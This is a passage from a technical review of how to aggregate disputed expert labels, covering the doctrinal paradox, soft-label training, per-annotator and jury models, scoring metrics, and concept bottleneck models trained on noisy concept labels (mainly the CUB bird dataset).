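A group can avoid the contradiction by voting on only the premises or only the conclusion. In the premise-based procedure, the experts vote on P and on Q, and the rule determines the conclusion, so the radiologists would order a biopsy. In the conclusion-based procedure, each expert reaches a conclusion alone and the group votes only on the conclusion, so the radiologists would not order one. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) points out that the conclusion-based procedure leaves the group with no view on the premises. A concept dataset needs the group's views on the premises as labels.

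Which procedure finds the truth more often? Suppose each of three experts is right about each premise with probability 0.7, and all their judgments are independent. A majority is then right about a given premise with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion when the majority is right about both, which has probability 0.784² = 0.61. A single expert accepts both premises with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The conclusion-based procedure needs at least two such experts, which has probability

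0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485

If only one premise is true, the premise-based procedure fails when a majority accepts each premise, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.17. A single expert makes the same mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a majority of experts makes it with probability 0.21³ + 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 = 0.11. If both premises are false, the probability of failure is 0.216² = 0.05 for the premise-based procedure, 0.3² = 0.09 for a single expert, and 0.02 for a majority of experts.

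| | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| One premise false | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Both premises false | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The premise-based procedure is therefore more likely to accept a false conclusion, and the conclusion-based procedure is more likely to reject a true one. For the radiologists, the first mistake leads to an unnecessary biopsy and the second to a missed one. When either P or Q is enough for the conclusion, the risks are reversed.

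*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) works out when each procedure is better. It compares the rate of rejecting true conclusions with the rate of accepting false ones in the harder case, where only one premise is false. With three experts who are each right 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure is better unless false acceptances count more than about 2.3 times as much as false rejections (0.7/0.3). That weight should reflect both how common false conclusions are and how much harm accepting one does.

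When both premises are true, adding experts widens the gap between the two procedures. With 11 experts, Alabert and Farré calculate that the premise-based procedure accepts the true conclusion with probability 0.85, compared with 0.47 for the conclusion-based procedure. The conclusion-based procedure does worse than with three experts because each expert has less than an even chance of accepting both premises, so a larger group is more likely to reject the conclusion. List shows that this happens whenever experts are right about each premise less than about 70.7% of the time (the square root of 0.5). Above that level, adding experts eventually helps both procedures.

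Long chains of reasoning need much more accurate experts. Suppose a solution has ten steps, all sound, and each expert judges 90% of steps correctly. One expert accepts the whole solution 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a majority vote of three experts on the verdict accepts it 28% of the time. Majority votes on each step accept all ten steps 75% of the time. If exactly one step is wrong, the step votes accept the whole solution about 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the verdict vote. An overseer mainly worried about accepting flawed reasoning might still prefer the verdict vote.

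These figures include correct conclusions that the group reached through a mistaken premise. When only one premise is true, the premise-based procedure is right 83% of the time, but the majority is right about both premises only 61% of the time. List also calculates success "for the right reasons", which for the conclusion-based procedure means that a majority of experts hold the correct view of both premises. In the example, the probability of this is 48.5% whichever premises are true, so the premise-based procedure always does better by this standard. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, reach the same general result. Success for the right reasons is the more relevant standard for oversight of intermediate concepts, because the labels are meant to check the reasons.

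### Independence and competence

The calculation assumes that each expert judges the two premises independently. List warns that the results depend heavily on this assumption. If each expert is always either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree, and each is right with probability 0.784. Real experts probably fall between these two cases. As with the LIDC-IDRI ratings, a suspicion of cancer could influence both labels. That would make contradictions rarer, but only because the concept labels would partly repeat the diagnosis.

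The experts' mistakes also have to be independent of one another, as in the Dawid-Skene model. Dietrich and List prove that if experts are independent, similar in ability and more likely than not to avoid erring in either direction on every question, the median's chance of being correct rises toward certainty as the group grows. The median is the majority vote when questions are yes-or-no. Contradictions then become rarer, because the truth is consistent. But Dietrich and List call these assumptions "very unrealistic", since experts talk to one another, share evidence and can all be misled by it.

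In a more realistic version, Dietrich and List allow for common influences and assume only that experts tend to be competent, so most of them can be wrong about a misleading case. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. For example, adding radiologists can correct an individual's mistake, but it can't recover detail missing from a blurred scan.

Language models used as judges show how shared errors weaken a vote. *STRIVE* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on 30 items whose correct labels came from people. All 11 got the same five items wrong, so no voting rule could have gotten them right. Among the five weaker configurations, a majority vote was right 33% of the time, while the best single model was right 47% of the time. Voting also lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points among the six stronger ones.

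All these results also assume that each premise has a true answer. If radiologists require different amounts of change before calling it growth, the choice of procedure partly determines whose standard is used.

### Consequences for labelled datasets

If a dataset records the majority label for each concept and for the answer, the nodule in the first table would be recorded as spiky, grown and not needing a biopsy, a combination that no radiologist gave. A concept bottleneck model trained on this case would learn that a spiky nodule that has grown needs no biopsy. If a model instead followed the hospital's rule, and a radiologist corrected its concepts to match the record, its answer would contradict the recorded one. These consequences are inferred from how voting and training work, not from experiments on trained models.

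Majority views on the steps strictly contradict the majority conclusion only when a rule connects the two. A spiky border makes cancer more likely but doesn't prove it, so a spiky nodule with a benign biopsy is unusual but not inconsistent. The risk of contradiction is higher with proof steps and formal diagnostic criteria, because the verdict is supposed to follow from them.

Even without a rule, voting on each concept separately can hide something most experts saw. Suppose one radiologist describes a nodule's border as spiky but not lobed, a second as lobed but not spiky, and a third as neither. The majority labels are "not spiky" and "not lobed", which together describe a smooth border, although two of the three radiologists saw an irregular one.

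Such composite descriptions are probably common when there are many concepts. With ten yes-or-no concepts and three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time, the majority's list of labels matches none of the experts' lists in about 20% of cases, rising to about 73% if each expert is right only 70% of the time. But a list that nobody gave can still be the best available. At 90% accuracy, the majority's list is entirely correct 75% of the time, compared with 35% for a single expert's list. Combining labels this way works well when experts make unrelated mistakes, but if they apply different standards, the result can mix parts of several coherent views into one that none of them would defend.

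### Keeping judgments whole, voting on premises or flagging

One remedy is to adopt all of a single expert's judgments. Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, study rules that return all the answers of the person who best represents the group. The result is as consistent as that person's own answers and is much easier to compute than the best compromise among all consistent sets of answers. However, it includes that expert's mistakes, which matter more as the list of concepts grows. It also doesn't settle the biopsy example, because any two of the radiologists differ on exactly two of the three answers, so all three radiologists are equally representative.

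Another option is to vote only on the premises and calculate the answer from them. This keeps the reasons visible and guarantees that they fit the answer. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) found that this approach tracks the truth best when both the reasons and the decision must be right. It can be hard to implement because it requires a rule that the experts accept and a clear choice of premises. List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a radiologist who is confident that a nodule is harmless may take this as a reason to doubt that it has grown. When the answer comes from an independent source such as a biopsy, replacing it with a calculated one would discard the best evidence in the dataset.

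Developers can also flag the conflict and leave the case undecided. List and Pettit describe a systematic version, in which a group accepts a proposition only with a very large majority and otherwise takes no position. With k linked propositions, support has to exceed (k − 1)/k to rule out contradictions. The biopsy example has three propositions, so more than two-thirds of the experts must agree, which for three radiologists means all of them. Requiring this for every label would leave many cases undecided, so flagging only the cases in which the majority views contradict each other is more practical. In the worked example, these are 2% to 13% of cases, few enough for another expert to review.

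Flagged cases deserve that review because the votes provide little evidence about whether the conclusion is true. Suppose P and Q are independent, and each was equally likely to be true or false before anyone voted. Two experts accept P and one rejects it. Since the experts are equally reliable, the rejection cancels out one acceptance, which leaves P with a probability of 0.7. Q also has a probability of 0.7, so the probability that both are true is 0.49. The premise-based and conclusion-based procedures would each give a definite answer even though the conclusion is about as likely to be true as false.

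The contradiction arises because the dataset rounds each probability to yes or no. Rounding 0.7, 0.7 and 0.49 gives "yes", "yes" and "no", although the three numbers are consistent. Storing the probabilities, or the experts' original votes, avoids the contradiction without requiring anyone to choose a procedure, but the model then has no single correct value to learn from.

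## Training on the spread of expert labels

Developers can train a classifier to match the split of expert votes rather than a single correct value, because it already outputs a probability, such as a 60% chance that a nodule has a spiky border. The three methods below differ in how much information they use about who gave each label.

| Method | Training data | Loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Each item with its vote shares | Cross-entropy between the vote shares and the prediction | One probability per label |
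| One output per annotator | Each item with each annotator's label | Sum of the errors for the annotators who labelled the item | One predicted label per annotator |
| Jury learning | The same, plus annotators' backgrounds | Squared difference from each annotator's rating | Predicted verdict of a chosen panel |

### Soft labels

Suppose three of five radiologists call a border spiky, and let q be the model's probability that it is. Training on the vote share minimises

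loss = −0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, write out the general rule: the gradient on the model's raw score for a label is q minus the vote share. If the model currently gives 0.9, the gradient is 0.3 and training lowers q. With the majority label as the target, the gradient would be 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and training would push q further towards certainty.

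Hard labels can have the same effect if the model trains on a randomly chosen vote each time the image comes up. The vote is "yes" 60% of the time, which raises q, and "no" 40% of the time, which lowers it. The two effects balance when q is 0.6.

However, a label of 0.6 doesn't show why the vote split. All five radiologists may be unsure, or three may be certain that the border is spiky and two certain that it isn't, because they define "spiky" differently. A sharper scan might settle the vote if they are unsure, but not if their definitions differ.

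In the best-known test, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels from online workers for 10,000 low-resolution photographs, about 51 per image, in ten categories such as cat, deer and ship. They trained eight types of image classifier on the vote shares ("soft labels") and, for comparison, on the original single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on images similar to these photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less typical ones, such as an ibex that counted as a deer. Cross-entropy with the correct label, which penalises confident mistakes, improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the similar images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the less typical ones.

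Peterson and colleagues also tried labelling every image in a category with that category's average vote shares. One classifier's cross-entropy with people's votes on unseen images was 0.54 after training on single labels, 0.42 with category averages and 0.34 with each image's own votes. Against the correct labels of another set of images, the scores were 0.62, 0.51 and 0.49. Most of the improvement on correct labels therefore came from information about which categories people confuse, while the votes on individual images mainly helped to predict where people would disagree.

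Later results on accuracy are mixed. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.75% to 55.30% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but did not change it significantly for politeness or for a harder subset of Peterson's images. They brought predictions closer to the vote shares on all three datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in distance of 32%, but their published scores give 32% for the images, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentences, an average of 20%.

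Some of the accuracy gained from soft labels may come from correcting bad labels, because a new panel can outvote an original mistake. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) isolates this effect by also training on the new majority label. On the more ambiguous of its two image datasets, accuracy was 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher with soft labels than with the majority label.

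### What two raters can miss

Expert datasets rarely have 51 votes per item. Suppose 70% of qualified experts would say "yes" to an item, and two of them are chosen at random. Both say "yes" with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both say "no", the minority view, with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the item looks unanimous 58% of the time.

| Experts per item | Chance that all agree | Standard error of the vote share |
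|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.14 |
| 50 | Less than 0.1% | 0.06 |

Two votes per item can still be enough to train a useful model, because errors average out over similar items. Suppose 70% of experts would vote yes on each of a thousand similar nodules. With two votes per nodule, the share of yes votes will average about 0.7, and a model that treats the nodules alike will learn roughly that value. This doesn't help with an unusual nodule, and two votes are too few to check whether the model's 0.7 is right for any particular nodule.

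Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested smaller panels by drawing between 5 and 50 votes per image from Peterson's data. Cross-entropy with the full vote shares was 0.728 after training on majority labels, 0.586 with soft labels from five votes and 0.510 with soft labels from all the votes. Five votes gave about two-thirds of the improvement that all the votes gave. Training on the five votes one at a time lowered cross-entropy slightly further, to 0.565. They did not test two votes. Most of the disagreement in these data is in about 30% of the images, so five votes might help less where more of the items are contested.

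### A separate output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep track of who gave each label. A shared language network turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. The loss adds up the errors only for the annotators who labelled the text, so each output layer learns from one person's labels while the shared network learns from everyone's.

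This can separate the two explanations for a three-to-two vote. If three radiologists consistently accept borders of this kind and two consistently reject them, the model's outputs will move towards 1 for the three and towards 0 for the two. If all five waver on similar images, the outputs for all of them will stay near 0.6. But an output may also stay near the middle because the model has seen too few of that person's labels.

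In the main experiment, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 social media posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The researchers scored predictions of the majority label with F1, which balances missed hate speech against false alarms. The model with separate outputs scored 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels and 53.5 for 18 separate models. The spread of its predicted labels also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than an ordinary model's confidence did. However, a model trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so separate outputs are most useful when it matters who disagrees.

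The method needs many labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments with 82 annotators, it beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The 186 HealthBench physicians gave an average of 327 labels each, or fewer than ten per criterion. That is hardly enough for a model to learn that a physician is strict about one criterion and lenient about another.

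*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models clusters of annotators who tend to agree, as a compromise between using majority labels and modelling each annotator separately. On subjective language tasks, this outperformed both. It may suit expert panels with few labels per person, but clustering could hide a standard that only one expert holds.

### Predicting how a chosen panel would vote

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that people who have to act on a disagreement need to know who disagrees and why, which a vote share can't tell them. Their method has three steps:

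1. A model predicts how every annotator would rate an item, based on the text, the annotator's identity and background details such as gender and politics.
2. The developer chooses the make-up of a panel, usually of 12 people.
3. The software fills the seats at random with matching annotators and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many panels and reports the median result.

Suppose the model predicts that 80% of cardiologists and 30% of family doctors would accept a chatbot's advice. A panel of six cardiologists and six family doctors would accept the advice with 55% of the vote, while a panel of two cardiologists and ten family doctors would reject it, with 38% in favour. The mix of doctors affects an ordinary majority vote just as much, but nobody has to choose or defend the mix in that case.

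Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a model that made one prediction per comment. A version given people's backgrounds but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so individual differences mattered more than group differences. For 550 panels of ten real annotators, the error in predicting the panel's average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the single-prediction model.

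Eighteen online moderators then designed juries for a social media platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White members and changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of panel therefore affects classifications, but these results don't show that the new decisions were better.

Choosing panels by professional background might matter less among experts, since disagreement in HealthBench did not differ significantly between medical specialties. The members of a predicted panel have also never seen the item, so the panel can't replace a real one. Developers could use its vote to help decide which cases to send to experts, but they shouldn't present it as the experts' approval.

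### How well models predict disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which had fifteen teams and covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. In one task, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item, and in the other they predicted each annotator's label.

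*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, which fine-tuned a language model and showed it as many of an annotator's past labels as would fit. These examples helped greatly, while details such as the annotator's age and gender had a negligible effect. The system in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) came second using ten examples per annotator. The top three systems all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution.

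When predicting individual annotators' irony labels, always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time. No other team did significantly better than the simple guess. On paraphrases, the best system cut the error from 0.362 to 0.080, but the leading systems used the annotators' written explanations of their labels as input. An overseer won't have an expert's explanation for a case the expert hasn't judged. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how these systems would handle a new expert.

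Other researchers ask language models to predict disagreement without training them on annotators' votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 setups on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On items that had divided the annotators, reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. A sample of the reasoning models' responses showed that they usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller related models, which newer models have since outperformed.

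Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt doesn't reliably help. Ni and colleagues found that it improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) found that four small open models often missed part of the range of human judgments when given examples. In one of the few attempts with experts, He and colleagues gave language models the writing and doctoral dissertations of individual education experts, but the models' labels varied little from one imitated expert to another.

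Models are more useful for finding contested cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models labelled texts from earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models therefore tended to disagree with people on the texts that people disagreed about among themselves.

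### Scoring without a single correct answer

| Score | What it can reward wrongly |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the majority label | Certainty: on a 60–40 split, predicting 100% scores the same as predicting 60% |
| Distance from the vote share | Always predicting a typical split, or exaggerating the majority when there are few raters |
| Correlation between predicted and actual disagreement | Favouring the wrong side: predictions of 20% and 80% "yes" imply the same amount of disagreement |
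| Accuracy on each annotator's labels | Repeating each annotator's usual answer |

Accuracy and distance from an expert's labels can favour different training methods. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) reports a rare test with soft labels from an expert, who could divide a manuscript page between several types of script. On transitional pages, training on single labels gave 44.3% accuracy and training on soft labels gave 24.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Soft-label training came closer to the expert's labels, with a distance of 0.275 compared with 0.386. Neither score is neutral, because accuracy was measured against a "correct" label that was only a convention on these pages, where the expert had not preferred any one script. The distance score is similar to the one that soft-label training directly reduces.

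Distance can also give an uninformative model a good score. Ni and colleagues tested their models on items where between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view. A model that always predicted 50% would have an error of at most 0.17, yet the prompted models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. The lowest error in the test, 0.094, came from a small model trained on chatbot preferences. On a random sample of the same kind of data, its predictions of disagreement were almost uncorrelated with actual disagreement (0.003).

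Another problem is that, with few raters, Manhattan distance can favor a wrong prediction over the correct one. This measure adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. Leonardelli and colleagues used it, among other measures, in place of cross-entropy because earlier work had found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. Suppose 80% of experts would say "yes" and two of them vote. They both say "yes" 64% of the time, split 32% of the time and both say "no" 4% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 80% will differ from their vote share by 0.26 on average, while a model that predicts 100% will differ by only 0.20. Cross-entropy and squared error don't have this flaw, because their best expected score comes from predicting the true share.

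A model's accuracy on an individual annotator's labels should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing that annotator's most common label. For the strict psychiatrist in Jafari's study, a model that always predicted a 2 for boundaries would be 92% accurate.

### When the preserved labels are mistakes

Because all three methods keep every label, they also keep the errors. Suppose every expert would accept a reasoning step on careful reading, but each mislabels 10% of steps by accident. On average, 90% of the votes on such steps will be to accept, and a model trained on those votes will predict that 10% of experts reject the step, when none would on careful reading.

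One reply is to remove errors before training. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. GPT-4 found errors better than the other automatic methods but worse than people. If an expert rejects their own explanation for a label, that is good evidence that the label was a mistake. Rejection by colleagues is weaker evidence because they may be applying a different standard.

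Another reply is to keep the labels but estimate reliability separately from perspective. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest predicting each annotator's label, then weighting the predictions by how trustworthy each annotator is. If trustworthiness depends on agreement with others, the weighting again penalizes experts who hold a minority standard. Judging trustworthiness by whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again avoids this penalty.

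Repeat labels can also correct the vote share. If experts slip at random at a rate e, they will change their own labels on 2e(1 − e) of the items, which is 18% when e is 0.1. The share without slips is then

(observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

When the slip rate e is 0.1, the correction raises an observed share of 0.9 to 1 and an observed share of 0.6 to 0.625. This removes the false disagreement about the sound step while leaving a real split almost unchanged. The correction assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions and on every item, which is doubtful for hard cases.

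### From lay annotators to experts

The calculations about vote shares and small panels apply to any annotators, but the experimental gains may not carry over to experts. Most of the evidence comes from lay people judging subjective language, while Peterson's workers labelled blurry photographs with known categories. Experts may disagree both because information is missing, as in the photographs, and because they apply different standards, as in judgments of hate speech. They may also rely on details that the model never receives, such as a patient's earlier scans, in which case no training method can teach the model to predict when they will disagree.

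Of the three methods, soft labels are the most practical for experts because they don't require thousands of labels from each person. Even so, developers should store each label with an anonymous identifier for the expert who gave it. They can calculate a vote share or majority label from these records, but they can't work out from a vote share which experts disagreed.

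## Concept bottleneck models under disputed concept labels

A concept bottleneck model uses concept labels to learn to predict concepts and to learn which answer goes with which concepts. Anyone who corrects a predicted concept supplies another label. A disputed label can cause errors at each of these three points. Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species.

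### What "concept accuracy" means on CUB

CUB has two sets of concept labels. For the original set, one crowd worker per photograph marked which of 312 features were present, such as a red wing or a curved beak, and how certain they were. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues replaced these marks with a majority vote per species, so every photograph of a species received the features that workers had marked in most photographs of that species. They kept 112 concepts, and most later studies use their version.

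Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the pairs where the worker was fully certain removes nearly half of them but raises agreement only to 84%, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

Some conflicts arise because a bird's legs or tail are out of view. Others arise because males and females of a species look different, and the vote assigns both the more common plumage. Workers also made mistakes, such as marking tail features when only the head was visible. In 64–65% of conflicts, the worker marked a feature that the species label lists as absent. Hidden body parts can't explain these cases, but less common plumages and mistakes can, and so could disagreement about where grey ends and brown begins.

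The workers were not bird experts, so CUB can't show how often experts would disagree. In many of the conflicts, the two labels also answer different questions. "Does this species have yellow legs?" and "Are yellow legs visible in this photograph?" can have different correct answers, but both have the same concept name.

This affects what a high concept accuracy means. In the audit, a standard concept bottleneck model matched 94.8% of the species labels. A model that reproduced the workers' marks perfectly would match only 82%, while one that recognised the species and looked up its list of features would match 100% without checking any of them in the image. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that scores well above 82% must come from recognising the species. That is slightly too strong, because a good model could also exceed 82% by avoiding the workers' mistakes. If workers erred at random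 on 10% of pairs, the visible features would match the species labels about 90% of the time. A model that reported only what is visible could reach 94.8% only if the workers had erred on about 14% of pairs.

The audit also included classifiers that received the workers' marks but no photographs. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas reported accuracy for concept models is commonly 70% or more. A model that sees the photograph could exceed 37.5% because the marks contain errors and the photograph shows shades that a yes-or-no mark leaves out. But the gap is large enough to question where the rest of the concept models' accuracy comes from.

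Much of the species information in a model's concept scores seems to come from parts of the photograph other than the body part each concept describes. When the researchers restricted a model to small patches of the image, the accuracy with which they could predict species from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the model often used the wrong part of the bird. After training on species labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, its scores peaked near the right body part 80% of the time for concepts about the head but 18% of the time for concepts about the body. After training on the workers' marks, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is a strong clue to the species, so a model trained on species labels can predict all the concept labels from the head.

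A user who inspects the beak and corrects "curved beak" may therefore be changing a number that the model uses as general evidence about the species. The audit did not test corrections directly, but it tested whether concept scores respond to the relevant evidence. It used a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a visible score. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone checking the scores would not have seen why the prediction changed.

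### What random label errors do

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping a fixed share of CUB's species-level concept labels before training. The fourth column below converts concept accuracy into the average number of wrong concepts per photograph, out of 112.

| Labels flipped | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Wrong concepts per photograph | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
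|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 4 | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 9 | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 16 | 53.1% |

An 11-point fall in concept accuracy comes with an almost complete loss of species accuracy, partly because the errors are concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if it loses more accuracy than average, and about 23% of concepts meet this definition. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all susceptible.

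The researchers suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous, but also note that noise can obscure rare concepts. The second explanation fits better, because random flips affect clear and ambiguous concepts equally. One would also expect an accuracy below 50% from a model that predicts "absent" for a concept that is usually absent.

The last column shows that correcting the concepts doesn't fully repair a model trained on bad labels. With 40% of labels flipped, a user could correct all 112 concepts and still get a worse result than an uncorrected model trained on the original labels. The part of the model that turns concepts into an answer also learned from the flipped labels, so it makes errors even when given correct values. Wrong corrections also harmed these models more than the model trained on the original labels, which tolerated a few.

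The 99.8% in the first row is less impressive than it looks because correcting every concept gives the model the species' complete list of concept labels, which almost identifies the species by itself. Judging by CUB's workers, a user who entered only what they saw would differ from that list on about 20 of the 112 concepts. Collins and colleagues found that corrections based on species-level labels worked much better than corrections based on individual workers' labels.

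The benefit of correcting concepts also depends on which ones are corrected. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting five random concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five with the most uncertain predictions raised it to 71.2%. These corrections were always right, however. If experts also find the most uncertain concepts hard to judge, their corrections will be least reliable on those concepts.

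Random flips resemble accidental mistakes more than differences in standards. A radiologist who calls a border spiky only when the spikes are long will always differ from colleagues in the same direction, so collecting more labels from that radiologist won't cancel the difference. None of these experiments tested that kind of disagreement.

### A training objective that trusts labels less

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), which changes the concept loss. CPO samples a value for each concept from the model's current prediction and compares it with the recorded label. Training moves the prediction towards the recorded label only when the two differ. The method assumes only that the recorded label is better than the sampled value, not that it is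 correct.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The size of the push towards that label is

cross-entropy: 1 − p

CPO: (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9, the push is 0.1 with cross-entropy and 0.01 with CPO, so the model becomes certain of a label, including a wrong one, much more slowly with CPO. Penaloza and colleagues prove that label errors shift CPO's updates less than cross-entropy's in absolute terms. But CPO barely weakens the push from a label that the model finds implausible. At p = 0.1, the push is 0.81 with CPO and 0.9 with cross-entropy.

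The formula also makes CPO understate the size of the majority when experts disagree. If 80% of the labels on similar images are "present", cross-entropy converges to a prediction of q = 0.8. CPO converges to the value where 0.8(1 − q)² = 0.2q², which is q = 0.67. This prediction still favors the majority's label, but a developer can't read it as the share of experts who would say "present".

In one test, the researchers flipped 10% of the CUB labels that workers had given with the highest certainty, 20% at the next level, and so on. With these noisy labels, CPO raised species accuracy from the standard model's 0.733 to 0.793 and predicted the concepts better. Most of this gain has little to do with the added noise, because CPO also raised accuracy from 0.753 to 0.800 on the unaltered labels. The noise lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for the standard model and 0.7 for the CPO model.

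A loss of 2 points seems mild next to the collapse Park and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Penaloza and colleagues trained the two parts of the model together, which lets information about the answer shape the concept scores. When Park and colleagues trained a model this way on a dataset of 50 animals and flipped 40% of the concept labels, accuracy at identifying the animal fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%, but accuracy on the concepts fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, not far above guessing. Developers who monitor only the final answer could miss that the concepts have become almost useless to an overseer.

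### Corrections from people who are unsure

In March 2023, Collins and colleagues published what they describe as the first work on concept models to consider that the person making corrections may be uncertain.

The researchers began with simulated uncertainty. In one dataset, a model added up handwritten digits, which they could blend to make them ambiguous. In another, a model judged whether a chest X-ray was free of abnormalities, using 13 other findings as concepts, with uncertain findings set to 0.5. Models trained on labels of only 0 or 1 did not handle values in between well, so they benefited much less from corrections when the simulated user was even slightly unsure.

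Training on soft labels recovered part of the loss, even when the simulated user was either more or less certain than the training labels indicated. But the benefit disappeared when the training labels were too soft, probably because a label close to 0.5 gives little information about whether a concept is present.

Real uncertainty was harder to handle. CUB's workers had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", so the researchers had to decide what probability "probably" stands for. Their choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. They also had to decide which options a worker doubted. A worker may be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether it is pointed or dagger-shaped. Treating such workers as unsure about every beak shape made the corrections considerably less useful.

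To avoid such guesswork, the researchers asked 89 online participants to give probabilities directly. Each participant judged 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, for two birds, which produced 4,984 soft annotations. The participants tended to overestimate the probability of likely features and underestimate that of unlikely ones. Some of their judgments corrected the model's answer, but others made a right answer wrong. Training on soft labels derived from the original CUB marks helped again but did not solve the problem.

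The test may have made the participants look worse than they were, because the researchers deliberately included many photographs that models get wrong and judged the participants' probabilities against species averages. Someone who gave an honest 50% for a hidden tail could therefore count as poorly calibrated. The participants were also lay people, each expressing their own doubt, so the study doesn't show what happens when two confident experts contradict each other.

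### What later concept models changed

Later models represent uncertainty about concepts in more detail. Kim and colleagues' probabilistic concept bottleneck model, also from 2023, treats each concept as a distribution over possible representations and carries the uncertainty through to the answer. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), its uncertainty rises when something hides the relevant part of an image, and choosing corrections by uncertainty makes them more effective. This helps when information is missing, but experts who use different standards can still disagree about a clear image.

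In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) model how concepts vary together, so that correcting one concept also updates the others, which an ordinary concept bottleneck model would leave unchanged. For example, marking a bird's main colour as yellow raises the probability of a yellow crown, so the user needs to make fewer corrections. This update is approximate, but Park (2026) makes it exact in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* by assuming that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, each with its own typical combination of concepts. A correction changes the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, and the new type probabilities determine those of the remaining concepts.

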